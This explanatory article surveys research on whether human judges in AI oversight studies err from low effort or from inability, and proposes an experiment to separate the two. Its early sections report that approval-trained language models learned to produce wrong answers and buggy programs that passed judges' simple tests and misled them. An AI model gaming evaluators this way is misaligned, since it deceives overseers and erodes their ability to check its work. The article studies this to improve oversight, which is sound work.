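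The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires AI companies that compare a model with people to state how long the people were given. For full credit, companies must also state how long people actually took and what motivated them, since poorly motivated participants can make the human score artificially low. Wen and colleagues report all of this, so readers can see the ceiling on reading time.

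Recorded time can include idling, so the test cases are better evidence that judges were working. But in a pilot, judges averaged only 2.4 test cases per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. To match this habit, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs in training for passing the two simplest tests available. In the examples they describe, wrong programs from the trained model passed all of a judge's three to five tests, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%, yet the judge identified only the earlier one as wrong.

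The official tests, about 34 per problem, came from people with no time limit. These programs could be checked, since a judge who tried a few awkward inputs might have caught many of the errors. Judges stuck to simple inputs in both conditions, so the effort records can't show why they did. The judges may have lacked the time or the skill, or they may have thought three quick tests were enough.

The judges may also have put little effort into the reading task throughout. Before the training, their accuracy was only 57%, while the Mechanical Turk workers in the 2022 single-turn experiment reached about 72% in half the time and for much less pay. However, those workers saw arguments for both answers, so Wen's judges may have done worse because they saw arguments for only one.

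Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct, using the answer key instead of predicted approval, and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. Wrong outputs from these models misled judges far less often, which supports the view that the approval-trained outputs misled people. Low effort may have made the judges easier to fool, but it is unlikely to have caused the rise in errors by itself.

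### Pay that rewards overclaiming

For the programs, pay depended on confidence as well as accuracy. A correct verdict earned $9 if the judge claimed to be certain and $4 at 75% confidence. Answering "unsure" or giving a wrong verdict at 75% confidence earned $2, and a wrong verdict with certainty earned $1. The table shows the expected pay per program.

| How likely the judge thinks the verdict is to be right | Claims certainty | Claims 75% | Says "unsure" |
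|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $5.80 | $3.20 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 90% | $8.20 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Claiming certainty always pays best, even for a judge with no idea of the answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the payment rule is not a proper scoring rule. They wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

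Yet judges often chose 75%. They gave 75% confidence, rather than certainty, to most of the extra wrong programs they approved after training. Each of those choices gave up at least $2 in expected pay, and $3.50 if the judge really was 75% sure. Caution about money doesn't explain this well, because the worst result of claiming certainty was only a dollar lower than the worst result of choosing 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the judges knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. Some may also have misunderstood the scheme. Either way, they weren't simply maximising income, so calculating what effort was worth to them may not predict how hard they worked.

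By that calculation, judges had little financial reason to work. Someone who guessed and claimed certainty would have earned $5 per program. A judge who was right 68.7% of the time, the average before training, could have earned $6.50 per program by always claiming certainty. The nine minutes of checking were therefore worth $1.50, or $10 an hour, although total pay could exceed $40 an hour. On the trained model's programs, checking added only 34 cents per program.

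A proper scoring rule with the same range of payments would have given judges even less reason to check. Suppose a judge who gave the true answer a probability of *q* earned 9 − 8(1 − *q*)² dollars. Honest reporting would pay best, but a judge who clicked "unsure" without opening the program would get $7, while one who checked until 75% sure could expect $7.50. Under Wen's rule, which encouraged bluffing, the same checking raises expected pay from $5 to $7, a gain four times as large. Researchers who want both effort and honest probabilities therefore have to compromise or pay much more.

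### Did the training work as described?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report faults in the code behind the experiment. On the reading task, the model that predicted approval never saw the story. The model in training saw only the opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could mainly learn to sound correct. About 35% of the programming problems were also cut short.

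Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward, full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories, as in the original, and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the set-up.

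In the LessWrong version of the criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the approval model on purpose, because real people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. They also pointed out that cutting long inputs short is common in training software.

The criticism matters a great deal for the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, but less for the question of effort, because the human judges had the whole story and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment. The judges approved most of the wrong answers they saw from the trained reading models. It is much less clear how often they would see such answers from a properly trained model.

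### Half an hour with the web

Time was much less of a constraint for the people who tested GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023. Steel.dev, a site that publishes AI leaderboards, reports that specialists with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted use of the web. Guessing among the four answers would give 25%.

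Because these judges had skill, time and the freedom to search, their low scores suggest a real limit. If a search engine could have found the answers, capable people would have found more of them in half an hour. The specialists' much higher score also shows that most of the questions could be answered.

Guessing could explain the low score only if it was very common. If honest searching would have produced 50% accuracy, almost two-thirds of the answers would have to be guesses to bring the average down to 34%. If each guess took a minute, the other answers would have to average more than 80 minutes for the overall average to reach 30. That is hard to believe, though a validator could have searched for ten minutes, given up and left the timer running.

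The best-known part of GPQA is Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the expert validators answered these questions correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. This selection makes non-experts look worse than they would on a fresh set of questions. Questions can also qualify because the non-experts made little effort, as with the HARD label in *QuALITY*. A question that non-experts would get right 70% of the time by searching honestly has a 22% chance of passing the non-expert filter, but an 84% chance if all three guess instead.

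The non-experts' 34% can't be their score on Diamond, because the selection rule caps that score at one in three, but leaderboards often print it next to AI scores on Diamond. The experts' 65% can't be their Diamond score either, because the rule keeps only questions that they answered correctly. A fair comparison on Diamond would therefore show AI with a smaller lead over experts and a larger lead over non-experts.

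AI models now answer nearly all of these questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. A non-expert checking such a model would be right far more often by accepting every answer than by relying on half an hour of their own research.

### One participant in five

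Some judges can do well even when their group's average is low. For *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), researchers hired ten people through the data company Surge AI and paid them at least $20 an hour. Five answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and five answered questions from *QuALITY*. In each group, one person working without AI help scored far higher than the other four: 84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on *QuALITY*. Both also beat the AI model's best result.

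The researchers left these two people out because they wanted to test whether an AI could help people who knew less than it did. They couldn't rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the pair they thought one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Skill is therefore the more likely explanation, although all ten were paid by the hour and so had no financial reason to try their hardest. With the two included, average accuracy would have been about 62% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, so a finding that people can't do a task may depend on which people the researchers include.

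### Non-programmers judging code

In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, a group at New York University tried to make the knowledge gap as wide as possible by asking people who had never programmed which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce. The judges could question either two AI debaters or a single consultant, and they had a search engine. All five had already worked on the debates of Khan and colleagues, so they knew the format.

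Two small pilots each had ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, with easy code and GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, with harder code and Claude 3 Opus, they were right in eight debates and nine consultancies. Together, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. If judges were equally accurate in both formats, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

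Both errors in the first round of debates concerned the same function. It looks like the standard way to write a number in another base, but it subtracts where it should divide, so for 8 in base 3 it produces 222 instead of 22. A judge could discover this with patient arithmetic, knowing no more about programming than what the symbols mean. Another judge reported working through the computation step by step on one of the questions.

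The judges were persistent in conversation, averaging between 5.5 and 8.1 turns, but they hardly used the search engine. They ran about two searches per question and opened fewer than one website on average. Some searched for the name of a single variable, which could not have helped because the programmer had made the name up. That looks more like ignorance than laziness, because someone who doesn't know how code is written can't tell which parts are worth looking up. One reader of the post suggested asking both AIs what to search for.

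The post doesn't discuss the judges' motivation or pay. Its author blames the AI models, which were vague, contradicted themselves and sometimes argued for the other side. Dishonest consultants fooled almost nobody, so the experiment didn't create the situation it was meant to study. The author therefore doesn't count the experiment as evidence against debate.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal have since tested debates about code, logic and mathematics with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Some of the weaker judges summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it. Judges who don't engage with an argument may be unable to follow it. The same behaviour in a crowd worker would look like low effort, but these judges weren't working for money.

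## How can a study tell low effort from inability?

Test researchers face the same problem with exams that don't affect students' grades. A low score may mean that a student didn't know the answers or didn't bother to work them out. To tell these apart, researchers have paid some students for correct answers and looked for answers given too quickly for the student to have read the question.

### Paying students to try

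*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) tested whether American students do badly in international comparisons partly because they don't try. Tenth-grade students in the United States and Shanghai had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from PISA, a test used to compare 15-year-olds across countries. Some students had no money at stake. Others received an envelope containing $25 in one-dollar bills, or the equivalent in Chinese currency, and lost a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. They learned about the money just before the test, so it could not affect how much they studied.

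Gneezy's registry entry for the trial (2018) lists a final sample of 447 American students and 656 in Shanghai. Without the money, the Americans averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai students 20.5. The money raised American scores by about 1.5 questions and made no significant difference in Shanghai, so the gap narrowed from 10.3 questions to about 8.8. Sally Sadoff, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that the payments by no means closed the gap.

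Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same gain on the real test would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking. The estimate assumes that pay would not change students' scores in any other country, which the researchers tested only in Shanghai.

The money led American students of all abilities to attempt more questions, mostly in the second half of the test, where many had been leaving blanks. They also got a larger share of the questions they attempted right, so they weren't just guessing more. But scores rose mainly among students whom the researchers expected to get at least 11 questions right. The weaker students tried harder but gained little. Gneezy and colleagues suggest this was because they didn't understand the material.

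Low effort and inability therefore produced different results. Among the stronger American students, money raised both effort and scores, so low effort had been lowering their scores. Among the weaker ones, it raised effort but hardly changed scores, which suggests inability. In Shanghai, neither effort nor scores changed much. Those students may already have been doing their best, or $25 may not have mattered to them. The trial may also have missed a small effect, since the smallest gain it could reliably detect in Shanghai was about one question, according to its registry entry.

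### The retracted IQ result

For years, the strongest evidence that low effort distorts test scores came from Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*. They combined 46 samples, totaling 2,008 people, from experiments that offered some participants rewards such as money or sweets for doing well on an IQ test. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 in the others, which suggested that many people with low scores hadn't been trying.

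The researchers retracted the paper in May 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), they had included a 1978 study by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist whom a federal investigation later found to have fabricated other research. A journal had retracted the 1978 study over doubts about its data. Without it, the average gain was still statistically significant, but all four of the researchers' tests now showed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones. After the researchers adjusted for that bias, the gain was no longer significant.

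Warne (2025), in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, reports that the 1978 study had supplied almost a quarter of the data. Removing it reduced the average gain from 0.64 to 0.47 standard deviations, and adjusting for publication bias reduced it to 0.16, or 2.4 IQ points. Warne, who works for a company that sells an online IQ test, concludes that low motivation does not threaten IQ testing, but the figures come from the retraction notice. Breuning had tested students in special education classes, so his data probably also exaggerated the gain among people with low scores.

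More recent experiments also suggest that rewards have a small effect on IQ scores. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort but not intelligence*, 99 adults reported trying harder when paid for their results, but their scores didn't rise significantly. *Is trying harder enough* describes two larger experiments, with 500 and 1,237 Prolific workers. Everyone took a three-minute test that involved imagining folded paper, and half were then offered £2 to beat their first score on a second version. The offer raised the effort people said they would make but had no significant effect on their scores.

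The larger experiment can't rule out a useful benefit from trying harder, because the confidence interval for the effect of effort on scores ran from −0.07 to 0.62. People taking a three-minute puzzle test also have little chance to use extra effort, because they can't take longer or look anything up, whereas many judges in oversight studies can.

The method is still useful for oversight research. The researchers planned to check first whether the bonus had raised effort, and to stop there if it hadn't. If a bonus changes neither effort nor accuracy, the experiment can't show whether more effort would have helped.

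They also found that the timing of questions about effort matters. In a preliminary study of 393 adults, the effort people reported after a test correlated with their scores at 0.24, but the effort they had promised beforehand correlated at only 0.03. People who think they did well may conclude that they tried hard, and judges asked about their effort at the end of a study could make the same mistake.

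### Finding answers that came too fast

Response times can reveal some low effort without relying on what people say. In work on large-scale school tests, Welling and colleagues distinguish solution behaviour, in which someone reads a question and works on it, from rapid guessing, in which someone glances at it and picks an answer. In 2005, Wise and Kong turned this distinction into an index called response time effort:

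response time effort = items answered more slowly than the cut-off / all items.

Someone who answers 24 of 30 items more slowly than the cut-off scores 0.8. As *Response Time Effort*, a guide from a testing company, explains, researchers have to choose a cut-off that suits their test. There are several ways to do this:

- **Item length.** Longer items get a higher cut-off because they take longer to read.
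- **The spread of times.** Rapid guesses often form a cluster at a few seconds, separate from the slower answers. The cut-off goes in the gap between them.
- **Accuracy.** The cut-off is the time below which answers are no more accurate than guesses.

When there are only two possible verdicts, the accuracy method needs about 200 answers in a given range of response times to have a good chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from 50%. The method also fails when judges can see an AI's verdict, because judges who copy it immediately will be as accurate as the AI.

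Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, also note that the index is meant only for questions with fixed options that people must answer before moving on. It would work for a judge who reads one argument and chooses a verdict, but not for one who questions two debaters over several rounds.

Once researchers have identified the rapid guesses, they can adjust for them. Test designers usually estimate people's ability with a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the question. Such a model treats a wrong rapid guess as evidence that the person lacks ability and that the question is hard. Wise and DeMars corrected this in *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) with an effort-moderated model:

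chance of a correct answer = *s* × *P* + (1 − *s*) × 1/*k*.

Here *P* is the usual model's prediction, *k* is the number of options, and *s* is 1 if the answer was slower than the cut-off and 0 if it was faster. A rapid guess has the same chance of being right whatever the person's ability, so it no longer affects the estimate of that ability.

The effort-moderated model describes real guessing fairly well. *Modeling student test-taking motivation in the context of an adaptive achievement test* (2016) compared several models with the behaviour of students who had guessed rapidly on a school test, and only the effort-moderated model was consistent with that behaviour.

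### Correcting accuracy and time

An oversight study can make a similar correction with simple arithmetic. Suppose judges choose between two verdicts and get 70% right. A share *g* of their answers are rapid guesses, which are right half the time. If the other answers have accuracy *A*, then

0.70 = 0.5*g* + *A*(1 − *g*), so *A* = (0.70 − 0.5*g*) / (1 − *g*).

The table also shows the average time the study would record if a guess takes 5 seconds and a real check takes 90. The last column is the cost of that time at $12 an hour.

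| Share of rapid guesses | Accuracy of real checks | Recorded average time | Apparent cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 90 seconds | 30 cents |
| 10% | 72% | 82 seconds | 27 cents |
| 20% | 75% | 73 seconds | 24 cents |
| 40% | 83% | 56 seconds | 19 cents |

If 40% of the answers in a study are guesses, its averages will be 70% accuracy and 56 seconds per verdict, even though the judges who checked were right 83% of the time and took 90 seconds. Low effort therefore makes checking look less accurate and faster than it is.

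The formula also gives an upper limit on guessing. If 70% of answers are right, at most 60% can be guesses, because half of those would be right by chance and the other 40% of answers would all have to be correct.

The correction gives the accuracy of the checks that judges made. It doesn't show how accurate everyone would have been with full effort, because people who guess may be worse at the task. Suppose 20% of answers are guesses and the real checks are 75% accurate. If the guessers would have been right 55% of the time had they tried, overall accuracy with full effort would be 71%. Gneezy and colleagues make a similar point about school tests, where students who guess rapidly may have stopped trying because they can't answer the questions.

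Judges who can see an AI's verdict may copy it instead of guessing, so the formula should use the AI's accuracy in place of 0.5. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, judges copy 30% of their answers from it, and 80% of all their answers are right. The answers they actually checked are then right (0.80 − 0.30 × 0.90) / 0.70 = 76% of the time, so low effort makes human checking look more accurate than it is.

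### Slow but careless answers

Response times can't identify a judge who opens an item, reads messages for 90 seconds, and then guesses. Suppose that 20% of answers are rapid guesses, another 20% are slow guesses like this, and judges again get 70% right overall. A researcher who removes only the rapid guesses will count the slow ones as real checks and calculate that real checks are 75% accurate, when the true figure is 83%.

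The effort-moderated model also assumes that people make either a full effort or none. Many careless judges probably do something in between, such as reading both arguments but not looking anything up. Raising the time cut-off would catch more of them, but it would also exclude quick readers and people who spotted a decisive error in the first paragraph.

Easy gold questions can reveal some slow guessing. If anyone who looks at them can answer correctly, and a guesser is right half the time, the share of guesses is about twice the error rate. An error rate of 20% would imply that 40% of answers are guesses. If only 20% of answers were suspiciously fast, another 20% would probably be slow guesses. This method misses judges who recognise the gold questions or give up only on hard ones.

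### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could learn much more by varying pay, time and assistance in the same experiment. Earlier studies varied only some of these. Jain and colleagues varied pay and assistance, but not time. Parrish and colleagues tried several time limits, but their pay scheme rewarded guessing.

A better experiment could randomly assign each judge to one of the 24 combinations of these conditions:

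| What varies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Bonus per correct answer | None, 40 cents, $1.50 or $4 |
| Time allowed per item | 90 seconds or 10 minutes |
| Assistance | None, a debate, or one AI arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time |

The bonuses need to cover a wide range because even 40 cents may be too little, as in the earlier example. Testing several levels also shows whether accuracy has stopped rising. If accuracy improves between 40 cents and $1.50 but not between $1.50 and $4, more money probably wouldn't help.

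Every judge should get the same base fee and the same number of items, so that nobody can earn more by rushing or stopping early. They should learn about the bonus only after accepting the job, as the students did in the PISA experiment. Otherwise, larger bonuses might attract different people. Gneezy and colleagues also recommend simple rules, prompt payment and rewards large enough for people to care about.

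If each judge rates 20 hard items and five easy gold questions, a study would need about 130 judges at each of two bonus levels to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy. This estimate allows for some similarity among each judge's answers. To detect a 5-point difference in how much the bonus improves accuracy under two kinds of assistance, the study would need about 260 judges at each bonus level for each kind of assistance.

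A group of experts should judge the same items under the same conditions, including the bonuses. Comparing experts and non-experts on flat pay alone could mislead, because the experts might also care more about getting the answers right. The PISA experiment had this problem before the researchers offered money, because part of the gap between the countries came from American students not trying.

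Researchers should also record what judges do, such as which pages they open, what they search for, how far they scroll and what they ask the AI. A timer can't capture this activity, but records of it can also be ambiguous. The same problem arises in a second part of the retracted IQ paper, which needs no correction according to the retraction notice. Trained observers watched videos of boys taking an IQ test and rated their motivation, looking for signs such as refusing a task or quickly saying "I don't know". The observers agreed closely with one another, and the boys they rated as less motivated tended to score lower. But a boy who couldn't do the puzzles might also have given up quickly.

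Randomly assigning bonuses helps with this problem. If judges with a $4 bonus open twice as many pages as judges with none, the bonus probably made them work harder, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

### What each cause would look like

The accuracy figures in this table are invented to show the pattern each cause would produce. The first three rows are for judges working alone. The last row is for judges who hear one AI argue for the wrong answer, on items that unassisted judges get right 60% of the time.

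| Main cause of errors | No bonus, 90 seconds | No bonus, 10 minutes | $4 bonus, 90 seconds | $4 bonus, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 60% | 60% | 66% | 78% |
| Too little time | 66% | 78% | 66% | 78% |
| Inability | 60% | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| Misleading argument | 45% | 42% | 43% | 36% |

If low effort is the problem, a longer time limit makes no difference without a bonus, because judges don't use the extra time. With a bonus, they search more and their accuracy rises, especially when they have ten minutes. They may also make fewer mistakes on the easy gold questions.

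**Too little time.** Judges are already trying, so a bonus doesn't help. Accuracy rises when they have longer, even without one.

The results suggest inability rather than low effort if judges get nearly all the easy gold questions right, a bonus makes them search more without improving their accuracy on the hard items, and experts do well on those same items. If the experts fail too, the available material may not contain the answer, or the researchers' answer key may be wrong.

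When the AI argues for the wrong answer, misled judges do worse than they would have alone, and reading more carefully either doesn't help or makes them do worse. Judges who copy the AI would also do badly on these items, but they would answer quickly and open few pages. A bonus should make some of the copiers start checking, whereas judges who have read the argument and believe it may only become more confident.

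Researchers need to analyze the items where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong. Suppose the AI raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 80% when it is right and lowers it from 60% to 40% when it is wrong. If the AI is right half the time, average accuracy stays at 60%, and the AI seems to have had no effect.

Real results will probably reflect both low effort and inability, since some judges may be careless while others lack the necessary knowledge. A judge might also find one item easy and another impossible. The experiment could still show how much accuracy improves when judges have more reason to try, more time or better material.

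### When extra pay makes no difference

If judges with a large bonus are no more accurate than judges without one, they may be unable to do the task, but the experiment would have to rule out several other explanations.

The bonus may not have increased effort, either because it was too small or because judges didn't understand or believe the offer. If they spent no more time and opened no more pages, the experiment hasn't tested whether effort helps. It may also have had too few judges to detect a moderate gain, as with the bonus experiments described earlier.

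Some judges may not respond to a bonus for accuracy because they expect to fail, even if they could succeed. Researchers could pay some judges for the work itself, for example by requiring them to find and quote a passage that supports their verdict. If those judges become more accurate, they were able to do better, and the bonus had failed to get them to try.

Judges may also be working hard in the wrong way, like the face-labelling workers who improved with feedback but not with extra pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research by Gadiraju and colleagues in which training improved performance by 5% and cut the time taken by 40% across four kinds of crowd work. An oversight study could give some judges an hour of practice with feedback. If that improved their accuracy on new items, their earlier errors would have come from a lack of training, which researchers can easily fix, though not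 with a bonus.
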